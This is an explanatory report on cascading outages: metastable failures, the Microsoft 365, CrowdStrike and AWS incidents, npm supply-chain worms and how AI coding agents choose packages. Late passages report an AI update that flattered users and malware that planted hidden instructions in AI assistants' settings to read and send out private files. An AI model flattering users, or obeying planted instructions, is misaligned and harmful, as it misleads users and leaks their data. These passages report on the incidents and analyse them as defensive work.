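Staged rollout needs little extra equipment but slows every change. Front Door used to distribute customers' settings in 5 to 10 minutes. After the October outages, Microsoft raised this to about 45 minutes, but planned to shorten it again once other safeguards were ready. A customer who makes a mistake therefore also waits longer for the correction to take effect. For Cloudflare, a slow rollout would give attackers more time before its defences adapt. Testing each file on a few servers for a minute or two would be a reasonable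 compromise if any crash appears within that time.

A staged rollout also has to keep updates spread out when they resume after a pause. According to Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026), a temporary pause on updates to network gateways expired on 30 September 2026, and a large number of updates resumed within a short period. The restarting gateways requested their settings at the same time and overloaded the control plane. The incident affected 33 regions, and some gateways lost their connections to customers' private networks. After about 30 minutes of failed requests, these gateways loaded locally stored settings and reconnected. Static stability limited the damage, and it would have limited it further if the gateways had used the stored settings sooner.

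The main drawback of static stability is that it requires idle capacity. Suppose a service needs 100 servers and runs in three zones. To survive the loss of any one zone without starting new servers, it must keep 50 running in each, or 150 in total. With two zones it would need 200. Customers who save money by planning to start servers after a failure depend on the control plane during the outage. They also compete for capacity with everyone else who made the same plan, and in London some of them found that there was not enough.

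A server that keeps using old settings may miss a security update, and one that skips a failed check can let through requests it should have blocked. Google plans to let requests continue when a quota check fails, which is sensible for quotas but would be dangerous for passwords. Partial failures can also do harm. Cloudflare's older software did not crash in November, but it gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked suspected bots also blocked real people.

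Running in several regions is usually the most expensive defence, since the customer pays for a second set of servers and for keeping the data synchronised. The copies may also be slightly out of date, so a company that switched to another region during the AWS outage could have found its latest transactions missing until the copies caught up. The expense may be worthwhile for a hospital or a bank, but a small online shop might reasonably accept a day of lost sales every few years.

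A second region gives little protection when the provider's worldwide control plane fails, as Google's did in June 2025. The alternative is a separate system with its own software and settings, often from another provider. Staff must learn to run it and test it regularly. Microsoft has taken a similar approach by moving a first group of its own critical services to an independent Front Door network that runs on day-old settings, so a faulty change should cause problems on the main network before it can reach the independent one.

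## Overload that persists after its cause is gone

In the AWS outage of October 2025, the software that manages EC2 stayed overloaded after the database it needed had recovered. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) called this kind of self-sustaining overload a metastable failure. Engineers already had many names for particular cases, including "retry storm" and "death spiral".

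Brooker (2021), an engineer, thinks the paper overstates its own novelty, because people in control systems, health care and operations research have long known about such problems. The phenomenon dates back to at least 1990, when AT&T's switches kept disabling each other for nine hours after a fault that lasted a few seconds. The paper is more useful for showing that outages that look very different can have the same structure.

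### Stable, vulnerable and failed states

Bronson's framework has three states. In the stable state, load is low enough for the system to recover from any temporary overload by itself. In the vulnerable state, the system still works normally, but a large enough disturbance, called a trigger, can push it into the third state, metastable failure. In that state, a feedback loop keeps the system overloaded, and it completes very little useful work.

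*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) describes a database that can answer 300 requests per second. Adding a cache, which stores copies of popular answers and handles 90% of requests, raises the system's capacity to 3,000 per second. If the cache loses its contents, all 3,000 requests go to the database. The database becomes so slow that the application stops waiting for its answers and never copies them into the cache. The cache therefore stays empty and the database stays overloaded, even after the cache servers are working again.

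The owner could avoid this danger by accepting only 300 requests per second, but the cache would then add no capacity. Operators therefore usually choose to run their systems in the vulnerable state.

### How retries multiply

The most common feedback loop involves retries. A client, the program that sends a request, waits for a fixed time (the timeout) and sends the request again if no reply has arrived. This works well when the network has lost a message. But if the server is overloaded, the second copy adds to its work, and the server may still be processing the first copy even though the client will no longer use the answer.

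Retries multiply when a request passes through several layers of software. Suppose there are five layers above a database, and each makes up to three attempts to call the layer below. If the database fails, the lowest layer tries it three times and returns an error. The layer above then retries, which leads to three more attempts on the database, and so on up to the top. A single request can produce up to 3^5 = 243 attempts on the database if every attempt fails and no layer stops early. If only one layer retried, the maximum would be three.

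### Why load must fall below its normal level

Suppose a server can process 300 attempts per second and normally receives 200 requests. Each client makes up to three attempts. A fault halves the server's capacity for a short time, and a long queue builds up, so every reply arrives after the client's timeout. Each request then leads to three attempts:

| Stage | Requests per second | Attempts per second | Capacity | Result |
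|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 200 | 200 | 300 | Replies arrive in time |
| During the fault | 200 | rises to 600 | 150 | The queue grows and replies arrive late |
| After the repair | 200 | 600 | 300 | The server is still overloaded |
| Operators block 25% of requests | 150 | 450 | 300 | The server is still overloaded |
| Operators block 55% of requests | 90 | 270 | 300 | The queue shrinks |

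Repairing the fault restores the server's full capacity, but the server uses it to send replies that arrive too late. To be sure of recovery, operators have to reduce the load below 100 requests per second, half of what the server handled easily before the fault. Once the queue has cleared, replies arrive in time and clients stop retrying, so operators can gradually let the other requests back in.

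Huang and colleagues give a general formula for this threshold:

stable load = normal capacity / (maximum growth in work × maximum reduction in capacity)

In the example, the threshold is 300/(3 × 1) = 100. If the overload also made the server work at half speed, the threshold would be 300/(3 × 2) = 50. If clients could retry without limit, no load would be safe.

The threshold is conservative, because a system running above it may still recover, depending on how severe the trigger is and how long it lasts. Vulnerability is therefore a matter of degree, which the original three-state description does not make clear.

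### How often it happens

Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and found 21 metastable failures. With one more from Twitter, they had 22 cases from 11 organisations. Retries sustained more than half of the public cases. Engineers' errors and hidden software bugs triggered about 45%, and sudden increases in load about 35%. Outages most often lasted between four and ten hours, though one at IBM lasted more than three days.

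These cases cannot show what share of all outages are metastable, because companies mainly publish reports on severe ones. The reports also lack detail, so the researchers had to use their judgement, and they marked several cases as only plausible. They also found that at least 4 of 15 major AWS outages over about a decade were metastable, which is more informative because the denominator is clear.

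### Reproducing the failure

The same researchers produced metastable failures deliberately. In one experiment, a client sent a steady stream of requests to a database with three copies, waited three seconds for each reply and retried up to four times. The researchers then briefly restricted the processor of the main database server:

| Processor capacity removed | Duration | Successful requests per second beforehand | Result |
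|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 10 seconds | about 6,200 | Recovery |
| 80% | 10 seconds | about 6,200 | No recovery |
| 80% | 9 seconds | about 6,200 | Recovery |
| 80% | 10 seconds | about 4,200 | Recovery |

In the run that failed, attempts rose to about 20,000 per second while successful requests fell to about 600. The database still had not recovered when the run ended after 500 seconds. The table describes single runs, so the exact boundary may partly reflect chance. But the experiment shows that a service can stay down after its full processing power returns, and that a lower initial load can prevent this.

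A metastable failure can occur without retries. The case from Twitter involved garbage collection, in which a program periodically reclaims memory it no longer needs. A longer queue of requests takes up more memory, so garbage collection uses more processor time. This slows the requests and makes the queue even longer.

During a load test on a busy day, Twitter's operators reduced the load three times. After the second reduction, the load was more than 20% lower than it had been shortly before the peak, but the success rate was still falling. The service recovered only after a restart. Huang and colleagues reproduced the loop in a small program and found that giving the program more memory made it less vulnerable.

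### Finding vulnerable systems in advance

Testing every combination of load, timeout and queue length on a real service would take far too long. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) describes a faster procedure developed at AWS. A mathematical model estimates within seconds which settings look dangerous. A simulator then checks those settings in minutes, and an emulator, which runs on real cloud equipment but does no useful work, checks them over hours. Engineers test only the most worrying settings on the real service.

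The main example is a server that can process 10 requests per second and normally receives 5. Clients wait five seconds for a reply and retry up to five times. In a simulation, the load rose to 15 requests per second for ten minutes and then returned to 5. The server remained overloaded when its queue could hold 150 requests, but recovered when the queue could hold only 35.

Waiting time explains the difference. At 10 requests per second, a request at the back of a queue of 150 waits about 15 seconds, but the client gives up after 5. With a queue of 35, it waits about 3.5 seconds, so the answer still arrives in time. Beyond a certain length, a longer queue only stores work that will be useless by the time the server gets to it.

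The emulator also stayed overloaded with the longer queue, though the share of requests that were retries was 20% higher than in the simulator. The method is better at identifying dangerous settings than at predicting exact numbers. By the time of publication, the team had simulated at most three dependent services together, fewer than failed in AWS's own outage five months later. *Modeling Metastability* (Haeberlen, 2025) proposes a simpler model that predicts whether a system has any metastable states, which could help engineers choose which services to study in detail.

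### The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026

On 12 November 2026, most users of Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, lost access to their mailboxes for almost a day. The main accounts are Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (20 November 2026) and an earlier post by Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive vice president.

The failure occurred in the network gateways, the servers that receive users' connections and pass them to Microsoft 365 services. In July, Microsoft had begun installing a software fix written for these servers. The fix contained a defect that caused lock contention, in which many tasks wait for the same shared resource. Under certain kinds of heavy load, the waiting tasks could use up a server's processor time and memory until it stopped responding.

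Microsoft installed the fix gradually over several weeks, and it ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. The company's load tests missed the defect because they used different traffic and focused on less powerful machines, while the contention was worse on newer machines with more processor cores. The gradual rollout could not reveal the defect either, because the conditions needed to trigger it did not arise until November.

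Three conditions then coincided. Microsoft runs two separate gateway systems so that many services can switch between them. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage* reports that a routing problem in the eastern United States caused timeouts in Teams, the company's chat and meeting service. At 01:07 UTC on 12 November, Teams automatically switched to the primary gateway, which also served Exchange Online. The second condition was reduced capacity, with nearly 14% of that gateway's capacity out of service. Lamanna attributed this to an unrelated issue the day before, but the final report attributes it to planned maintenance. The third condition was peak traffic in North America. The outage began at 16:20 UTC.

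The final report says that these conditions would not have disrupted the service without the defect. But with the defect present, the failure spread as follows:

1. Some gateway servers became overloaded and stopped responding.
2. Microsoft's traffic management system automatically sent their connections to working servers, as it does after any ordinary fault.
3. The extra connections made those servers more likely to hit the same defect.
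4. They stopped responding too, and their connections moved to the servers that remained.

According to Lamanna, more than 80% of the gateway servers were unresponsive within two hours. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026), based on the final report, applies this figure to North America only. Losing 14% of a group of identical servers raises the load on each remaining server by about 16%, but losing 80% makes it five times as high. This stage resembles Motter and Lai's model of load redistribution.

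The gateway consists of thousands of "capacity units" divided by region, so that trouble in one should not reach the others. iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage* reports that Lamanna blamed the failure of this containment boundary on "a separate issue", which he did not describe. Microsoft now plans to make the failure zones smaller and change how it distributes traffic, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft reveals how a hidden software defect spiraled* (2026). The change to traffic distribution matters more, because smaller zones would not help if the system kept moving a failed zone's load to its neighbours.

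Recovery was slow because the overload had become self-sustaining. Restarted servers immediately received the requests that had built up, and some of them stopped responding again (Mint, 2026). The outage continued through the North American night, long after the peak in traffic, so falling demand alone did not restore the service. Because the defect was still present and could stop any server under enough load, this was not a pure case of metastable failure.

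The engineers also misdiagnosed the problem at first. According to El Cronista, they did not establish until 19:20 UTC, three hours into the outage, that the main problem was the number of unavailable servers rather than a surge in traffic. Microsoft's usual tools for reversing a change could not quickly undo one from several months earlier, so engineers wrote an update that restored the old code. They had to take each server out of service, restart it, apply the update, restart it again and return it to use. They updated the servers in large groups, sometimes more than half of a region at once.

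By 07:20 UTC on 13 November, Microsoft had reversed the change on part of the capacity. The main disruption ended at 16:10 UTC, 23 hours and 50 minutes after it began. According to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026), Microsoft declared the incident resolved at 04:15 UTC on 14 November, after clearing the email backlog. Teams, SharePoint and OneDrive had recovered earlier by moving to the other gateway system, which Exchange Online could not do.

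Microsoft ruled out a cyberattack and AI tools as causes. Ordinary automation spread the overload by following a rule that usually keeps the service running.

### Remedies and how they fail

Engineers can weaken the feedback loop by limiting retries, spreading them out, rejecting some requests or temporarily stopping all calls to a failing service. These measures reduce the risk, but each can fail or cause new problems. Bronson and colleagues considered it an open problem to protect systems systematically against unidentified metastable failures.

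A retry budget limits retries to a fixed share of requests. With a budget of 10%, 100 requests can produce at most 110 attempts. If five layers each have such a budget, the total grows by a factor of at most 1.1^5, or about 1.6, compared with 243 in the earlier example. The drawback is that some requests fail unnecessarily during a brief fault. If the fault affects 30% of requests, a 10% budget allows retries for at most a third of them. A budget also has no effect on manual page reloads or on feedback through a cache or garbage collection.

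Backoff makes a client wait longer before each new attempt, perhaps one second, then two, then four. Jitter adds a random amount to each wait. Without jitter, 10,000 clients that lost their connection together might all return in the same second. Spreading them over ten seconds would reduce the rate to about 1,000 per second.

Backoff with jitter works best for a fixed group of clients that each wait for an answer before sending another request. If new users keep arriving, it only postpones the load. In the earlier example, 200 new requests per second with three attempts each would still produce 600 attempts per second once the delayed retries began to arrive.

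Load shedding means rejecting some requests so that the server can finish the others in time. It was the most common response in the incidents that Huang and colleagues studied, and Microsoft is working on it for its services after the November outage. But operators often do not know how much load to shed, and Twitter's service still needed a restart after three load reductions. A server that sheds requests at random may also reject the health checks that other systems use to decide whether it is working. A load balancer may then remove a healthy server, which increases the load on the rest.

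Rejecting requests also takes some work. Suppose a server can process 300 requests per second, and rejecting one takes a tenth as much work as answering it. If 600 attempts arrive each second, it can answer about 267. If 3,000 arrive, it spends its entire capacity on rejections. Load shedding therefore works best when it happens at the edge of a system, before a request has used much capacity, and when retries are limited.

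A circuit breaker is software in the client that stops sending requests to a service when too many of them fail. After a pause, it sends a few test requests and resumes normal traffic if they succeed. This gives the service time to clear its queue, but the breaker may also block requests that would have succeeded. If one of a database's ten sections fails, about 10% of requests may return errors, and a breaker set to trip at 5% would block access to the nine healthy sections as well. Breakers in thousands of clients may also resume traffic at about the same time and send the full load back to a service that has just recovered. Letting each client increase its traffic gradually reduces this danger but slows the return to normal service.

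## Faulty updates and shared software components

Microsoft spent several weeks gradually installing the defective fix that caused its November 2026 outage. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to its customers' Windows computers without a gradual rollout, and about 8.5 million of them crashed. The airlines, hospitals and banks that owned these computers had little in common except the same security product. Other software shares components less visibly, because programmers build most of it from free packages that other people maintain.

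### The CrowdStrike failure

CrowdStrike's Falcon installs a program called a sensor on each computer to watch for attacks. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and starts early so that malicious programs cannot start first. The whole computer can crash if a kernel driver tries to read memory it has no access to, whereas Windows closes only the program at fault if an ordinary program does this.

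CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two kinds of update. New versions of the sensor contain program code and AI models. CrowdStrike installed these first on its own computers and then on those of early adopters. Customers could stay one or two versions behind. Content updates contain only data, such as patterns for detecting suspicious behaviour. They had to reach customers quickly, so CrowdStrike released them without a staged rollout.

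CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the defect to February 2024, when version 7.11 of the sensor added a template for detecting attacks through named pipes, which are channels that Windows programs use to exchange data. The template had 21 fields, each holding a pattern to compare with a value, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. In the tests and the first few content updates, the 21st pattern was a wildcard, which matches anything, so the sensor never looked up the missing value.

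At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike released a file with a specific pattern in the 21st field. The company's automatic checker passed the file because its rules were also written for 21 values. The next time Windows reported activity on a named pipe, the sensor tried to take the 21st value from a list of 20, an out-of-bounds read. It treated whatever lay beyond the end of the list as a memory address. The address was invalid, and Windows crashed.

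CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27, 78 minutes after releasing it. Computers that were offline during that time were unaffected, as were all Mac and Linux computers. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update had affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines.

Several errors had to combine, as in Perrow's theory, but their interaction was foreseeable. CrowdStrike could have prevented the crash with either of two routine programming checks, testing the 21st field with a real pattern or having the sensor check the length of the list before reading from it.

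### Why people had to repair the computers by hand

Withdrawing the file did not help a computer that crashed every time it started, because it could not stay online long enough to download the corrected version. The usual repair, according to GeekWire, was to start the computer in safe mode, which loads only essential software, and delete the faulty file. TechRadar notes that staff had to do this separately on each computer unless they could automate it. At 15 minutes each, 8.5 million repairs would take more than 2 million hours of work.

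Disk encryption could slow the repair. Many companies encrypt their computers with BitLocker, a Windows feature that may require a 48-digit recovery key for access in safe mode. An employee at home would have to get this key from the IT department. If the department kept its keys on a server that had also crashed, staff had to repair that server first. If the server held the only copy of its own key, they faced a circular dependency.

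Most computers were working again within days. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97% of Windows sensors were back online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July. The remaining gap of about 1% is within the normal weekly variation.

### How the failure spread at Delta

The crashes were a common-cause failure, because no computer caused another to crash. The cascade began when services that depended on those computers failed. Insurance Journal (2024) reports that the failure grounded flights, forced broadcasters off air and left people without access to banking and health care.

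Delta Air Lines had the longest disruption among the large US airlines. It told lawmakers that the update had hit more than half of its computers, including many workstations at every airport in its network, according to Claims Journal's *Delta Rejects CrowdStrike Criticism, Sees $500M Hit From Cyber Outage* (2024). Cancelled flights left crews in the wrong places, and Delta had to reassign them. Skift's *Delta’s Meltdown Enters Day 4 After IT Outage* reports that its crew-scheduling system could not process so many changes. Delta had trouble locating its crews, so it cancelled more flights.

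On Monday 22 July, three days after CrowdStrike withdrew the file, Delta cancelled about 20% of its schedule. American and United had already restored their operations. This suggests that Delta's scheduling system prolonged the disruption more than the original crashes did. The comparison is not conclusive, because the other airlines may have lost a smaller share of their computers.

Delta estimated in a regulatory filing, covered by Fox Business, that it lost $380 million in revenue and had $170 million in extra costs. It expected to save $50 million on fuel because it had cancelled 7,000 flights, which makes the net loss about $500 million. The insurance firm Parametrix used a model, rather than company accounts, to estimate direct losses of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest US companies excluding Microsoft. Delta had better information about its own losses, but it blamed CrowdStrike and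 so had a reason to estimate them on the high side.

### Staged rollout and its cost

CrowdStrike now releases content updates in stages too, and checks for crashes and false alarms at each stage. This would probably have limited the outage in July 2024, because computers crashed so quickly after receiving the faulty file. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1% of those computers and waited a few minutes, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

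Customers can now also choose when to receive content updates. A hospital might update its office computers first and those in its operating theatres a day later. The delay gives attackers more time, as it would at Cloudflare. CIS's *Guidance for CrowdStrike Windows Outage* warns that if a customer pauses updates altogether, the sensor still works but becomes less effective over time.

### What the case implies for updates to AI systems

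AI did not cause the CrowdStrike failure. The faulty file contained ordinary data, and the sensor's AI models were part of the software that the company released in stages. The case is still relevant to AI companies because they can also change a system's behaviour without releasing a new model, for example by editing its standing instructions or safety filters. If these changes skip the staged release that a new model goes through, one error could reach every user at once.

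Recovery would usually be easier because most people use large AI models over the internet. The provider can restore the old version on its own servers, without anyone having to visit 8.5 million computers.

A harmful change to an AI system might be harder to notice than a crash, because a model that gives slightly worse advice keeps working. A staged rollout protects users only if the provider measures the kind of harm the update causes. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. The update had done well in the company's tests with a small group of users, and OpenAI began to withdraw it about three days after the full release.

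### Packages that need other packages

Programmers download packages from public registries such as npm for JavaScript, PyPI for Python and Maven Central for Java. They list the packages they want, called direct dependencies, in a file called a manifest. These packages often need others, which may need still more. The additional packages are called transitive dependencies, and the programmer may never have heard of most of them.

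*Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann et al., 2019) found that installing an average npm package meant trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers. If an attacker has a 0.1% chance each year of taking over each maintainer's account, independently of the others, the chance of taking over at least one of the 39 in a given year is 1 − 0.999^39, or about 3.8%.

Complete applications use many more packages. Black Duck, a software auditing company, reported in 2025 that the applications it examined contained an average of 911 open-source components. Its sample is not representative, because the companies in it had a reason to order an audit, but it is more recent and covers whole products.

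A manifest can specify one exact version of a package or a range of acceptable versions. With a range, a new installation normally gets the newest release in that range. It therefore picks up security fixes automatically, but also faulty or malicious releases.

### Four failures of shared packages

In March 2016, a developer deleted his packages from npm after a dispute over a name. One of them, left-pad, consisted of 11 lines of code that added characters to the start of a piece of text. Many projects depended on it, mostly indirectly through other packages, and programmers could no longer build those projects. Another developer published a replacement within minutes, but some packages required the exact version that had been deleted. npm restored that version after about two and a half hours and later restricted deletions. The deletion did not affect programs that were already running.

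The Log4Shell vulnerability of December 2021 was a defect in Log4j, a Java package that records what a program does. An attacker could send a program text containing a certain kind of address. When Log4j recorded the text, it could fetch code from that address and run it. This was a common-cause weakness, since many programs had contained the same defect for years. Repair was slow because of transitive dependencies, in which a package relies on Log4j through other packages. Google found that Log4j was more than one level down the dependency chain in more than 80% of the affected Java packages. The maintainers of each package in the chain often had to publish a new version before the next package could use it.

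Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work to xz, a compression tool for Linux, for about two years and became a trusted maintainer with the right to publish releases. In early 2024, this person released two versions with a hidden backdoor that could have let an attacker take control of some Linux servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logging in took about half a second longer than usual and discovered the backdoor before most servers had received the new versions.

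The worm known as Shai-Hulud, which appeared on npm in September 2025, spread by itself. VentureBeat (2026) reports that attackers gained access by tricking one maintainer into giving up a password, and that the worm then reached more than 500 packages. It proceeded as follows:

1. A developer installed an infected package, and the worm ran automatically.
2. The worm searched the computer for login tokens, which let a program publish packages without a password.
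3. It used the tokens to publish infected versions of that developer's own packages.
4. Other developers installed those versions, and the worm searched their computers too.

This case is the closest of the four to a branching process. Here λ is the number of newly infected maintainers, and it falls if npm removes the packages sooner or if fewer computers hold tokens.

### The attacks of 2026

Attackers used similar methods repeatedly in 2026. On 31 March, an attacker took over the account of a maintainer of axios, a package with over 100 million weekly downloads, and published two malicious versions. The versions were available for about three hours, according to Tafani-Dereeper (2026).

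The genuine axios release had a provenance record, a signed statement of where and how a package was built. The malicious release that VentureBeat describes had none, but npm did not require one. Requiring these records would stop some attacks. It would not have stopped the May attack on TanStack, a family of web development packages, because a record can show which process produced a package but not whether its code is safe. Attackers hijacked the project's automated release process and published 84 malicious versions with valid records, as The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (2026) reports.

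ChainDrop, a worm that appeared on 4 August, also published packages with valid records. It began with keyv, a data storage package, and infected 444 packages in under four hours, according to *ChainDrop npm Worm* (Likhith, 2026). It spread widely partly because a single maintainer controlled both keyv and another popular package, cacheable, which created what OSV (2026) calls a large blast radius. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) gives the infected packages' normal combined installs, which greatly overstate the number of infected computers. Many installations would have used older versions or taken place before or after the attack.

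Quick detection can limit such an attack. On 8 October, about 11 minutes after it appeared, researchers found a malicious release from Tensorlake, a company whose platform isolates AI agents from other systems. A victim should normally start the clean-up by cancelling any stolen tokens, but Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026) warns that in some circumstances this could cause the malware to delete the files in the victim's home directory.

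Requiring a person to approve each release would add slack. In a statement quoted by Snyk, SAP said attackers were able to publish infected SAP packages in April because its release process needed no manual approval. But approval is a burden for a volunteer who maintains dozens of packages alone, and it gives little protection if the attacker controls the volunteer's account.

### How AI coding agents choose packages

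AI coding agents write and change software with little supervision, and they sometimes choose the packages it uses. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 changes that agents proposed to software projects. Only 1.3% of these changes added a new dependency, and the agents used a diverse set of packages.

Agents may choose less safe versions than people do when adding or updating a package. Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, found that 2.46% of the versions agents selected had publicly known vulnerabilities, compared with 1.64% for people. A corrected version was already available for 87% of the vulnerable versions that agents selected. Overall, the agents introduced 98 more vulnerabilities than they removed, while people removed 1,316 more than they introduced.

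The second comparison is weak evidence about skill, because the agents and people may have been doing different work. People made nearly ten dependency changes per proposal, while agents made fewer than two. Some people were probably doing planned upgrades, which remove many vulnerabilities at once.

An experiment by Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, gives a better idea of why agents choose old versions. They gave two agents 60 programming tasks that did not mention any package, and ran each task three times. Among the runs in which the agent used the expected package, Claude Opus 5.5 chose an outdated version in 29% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 39%. Results varied greatly with the type of package:

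| Type of package | Claude Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions (automated build steps) | 100% | 100% |
| Maven (Java) | 20% | 63% |
| Cargo (Rust) | 12% | 8% |
| Go | 10% | 13% |
| npm and PyPI | 0% | 0% |

For npm and PyPI, the agents usually ran a command that looked up the newest version. GitHub Actions has no such command, so they relied on memory from training. Excluding GitHub Actions, the overall rates fall to about 10% for Claude and 22% for DeepSeek. An outdated version is also not necessarily unsafe, and the agents deliberately chose some because newer ones were incompatible with the rest of the project.

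Language models that choose package versions from memory could create a common cause of failure. DeepSeek chose the same old version of one Java testing package in all three runs. If thousands of developers use the same model, it may put the same outdated version into many unrelated projects, and a vulnerability later found in that version would affect them all. The experiment is too small to show how often this happens.

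Agents can also name packages that do not exist. Sharma and colleagues cite a study of 16 language models in which at least 5.2% of recommended packages were invented. An attacker who registers an invented name can put malicious code under it and wait for an agent to install it.

The speed at which agents install packages may matter more than any single choice they make, because each installation without a review removes a chance to stop a malicious package. Bloom Security estimates that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical computer and nearly 350 on a developer's, usually without anyone reviewing them, according to Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026). Bloom, a security company, has an interest in the problem, and its data come from only dozens of organisations.

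Attackers have begun to exploit AI agents. In February 2026, researchers found 19 malicious npm packages, some of which imitated AI coding tools. Help Net Security's *Self-spreading npm malware targets developers in new supply chain attack* (2026) explains that the packages changed the settings of genuine AI assistants to give them hidden instructions to read private files and send them out. ChainDrop left code in infected projects that could run when a developer or an AI agent opened a copy of the project. AI was both a target and a route for the malware in these attacks, but the attackers got in by other means, such as stolen accounts and imitation packages.

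Sharma and colleagues propose a program, YUL, that blocks an agent from adding any version of a software component except the newest. It corrected 93% of Claude's outdated choices and 96% of DeepSeek's. DeepSeek sometimes failed because it treated the correction as an attack. The new version numbers were not in its training data, and the message did not identify its source. Making agents trust such messages more would solve this, but could also make them easier to deceive.

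The larger problem is that the newest version is sometimes malicious. On 4 August, a rule like YUL's could have led an agent to an infected release of keyv. Many projects instead use a cooldown, a delay of several days before they accept a new release. A cooldown would have avoided the malicious axios and Tensorlake versions, which npm removed within hours, but it would also have delayed an urgent fix for a vulnerability like Log4Shell. A sensible compromise is to wait a few days for ordinary releases but skip the wait for fixes to vulnerabilities that someone other than the publisher has confirmed.

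## Disruption passed between firms by supply chains and malware

CrowdStrike's update stopped firms that all ran the same software. A stoppage can also spread between firms that share no software if one sells to the other. When a factory halts, its customers downstream run short of parts and its suppliers upstream lose orders. Malware can start such a cascade by halting a single firm, as it did at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) in 2025.

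### Days of stock and days of outage

A stoppage reaches a customer only if it outlasts the customer's stock. If nobody else can supply the part, then

days the customer stops = days of the supplier's outage − days of stock

and the customer doesn't stop at all if the answer is below zero. Suppose a chip maker halts for 10 days. It supplies a maker of control units, which supplies a gearbox factory, which supplies a car plant:

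| Firm | Days of stock | Days stopped | Days of stock (just-in-time) | Days stopped (just-in-time) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | – | 10 | – | 10 |
| Control-unit maker | 4 | 6 | 1 | 9 |
| Gearbox factory | 3 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Car plant | 5 | 0 | 1 | 7 |

Just-in-time production, in which parts arrive shortly before the factory needs them, saves the cost of storing parts but removes the slack that stored parts provide. A car plant needs thousands of different parts and stops when any essential one runs out.

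Some lost output can be made up later. If the car plant lost seven days and then ran 10% faster, it would catch up in 70 days. A restaurant that had to close usually could not recover the sales it missed, because its customers would have eaten elsewhere.

### Why orders swing more widely up the chain

The rules that firms use to refill their stock can amplify a change in demand. Suppose a shop and its wholesaler each aim to hold two days' worth of orders, and the shop's sales rise from 100 to 110 units a day. The shop orders 110 to replace what it sold and 20 more to raise its stock from 200 to 220, a total of 130. To raise its stock from 200 to 260, the wholesaler then orders 190 from the factory. A 10% rise in the shop's sales has raised orders to the factory by 90%. If sales then stay at 110, the shop's next order falls to 110, and the wholesaler, left with too much stock, orders only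 70.

This is the bullwhip effect. In the example, each firm multiplies the change by 1 + k, where k is the number of days of stock it aims to hold. Holding more stock helps a firm survive its supplier's outage, but can make its orders to that supplier swing more in ordinary times. Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997), in *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains*, describe another cause that matters after an outage. Customers who expect a supplier to ration a scarce product order more than they need, then cancel when it becomes available again.

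### What customers lose

In practice, a customer may find another supplier, so economists have tried to measure how much of the damage reaches customers. Barrot and Sauvagnat (2016), in *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks*, studied 30 years of major natural disasters in the United States. They could link suppliers to customers because listed American firms must name any customer that accounts for more than 10% of their sales. They compared customers' sales growth when a disaster struck a supplier's home county with growth at other times and in other firms, controlling for disasters that struck the customer itself.

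Customers' sales growth fell by 2 to 3 percentage points. Each dollar of sales that the suppliers lost led to $2.40 of lost sales among their customers. Sales did not rise above normal afterwards, so most of these losses were probably permanent. There was no effect when the supplier and customer were not trading at the time of the disaster, which is good evidence that the effect spread through their trade rather than through some wider effect of the disaster.

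Only suppliers of specific inputs, meaning ones that are hard to replace, passed the damage on to their customers. Barrot and Sauvagnat judged specificity by whether the product was a standard traded good, how much the supplier spent on research, and how many patents it held. A replacement for a patented sensor, unlike one for a steel bolt, may take months to design and test. The customer's other suppliers also lost sales, since a carmaker without gearboxes builds fewer cars and needs fewer tyres.

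The sample contains only listed firms and suppliers with a major customer, so the $2.40 figure does not apply to the economy as a whole. The two economists suggest on VoxEU that their results extend to other shocks to single firms, such as strikes. A cyberattack that halts a factory seems similar enough to include, although it leaves the building and machines intact.

### From single firms to national output

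Japan's earthquake and tsunami of March 2011 gave Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020) a chance to follow a disruption further. A credit agency's records identified the suppliers and customers of about half of all Japanese firms, including small ones. The researchers compared firms close to the disaster area in the chain of trade with firms several links away:

| Relation to firms in the disaster area | Fall in sales growth (percentage points) |
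|---|---|
| Customers | 3.8 |
| Customers' customers | 2.8 |
| Suppliers | 3.1 |
| Suppliers' suppliers | 2.1 |

The four worst-affected prefectures produced only 4.6% of Japan's output. Using a model of the whole economy, Carvalho and his co-authors estimated that the disaster reduced national growth by 0.47 percentage points in the following year. Without trade links between the disaster area and the rest of the country, the estimated reduction was 0.21 points.

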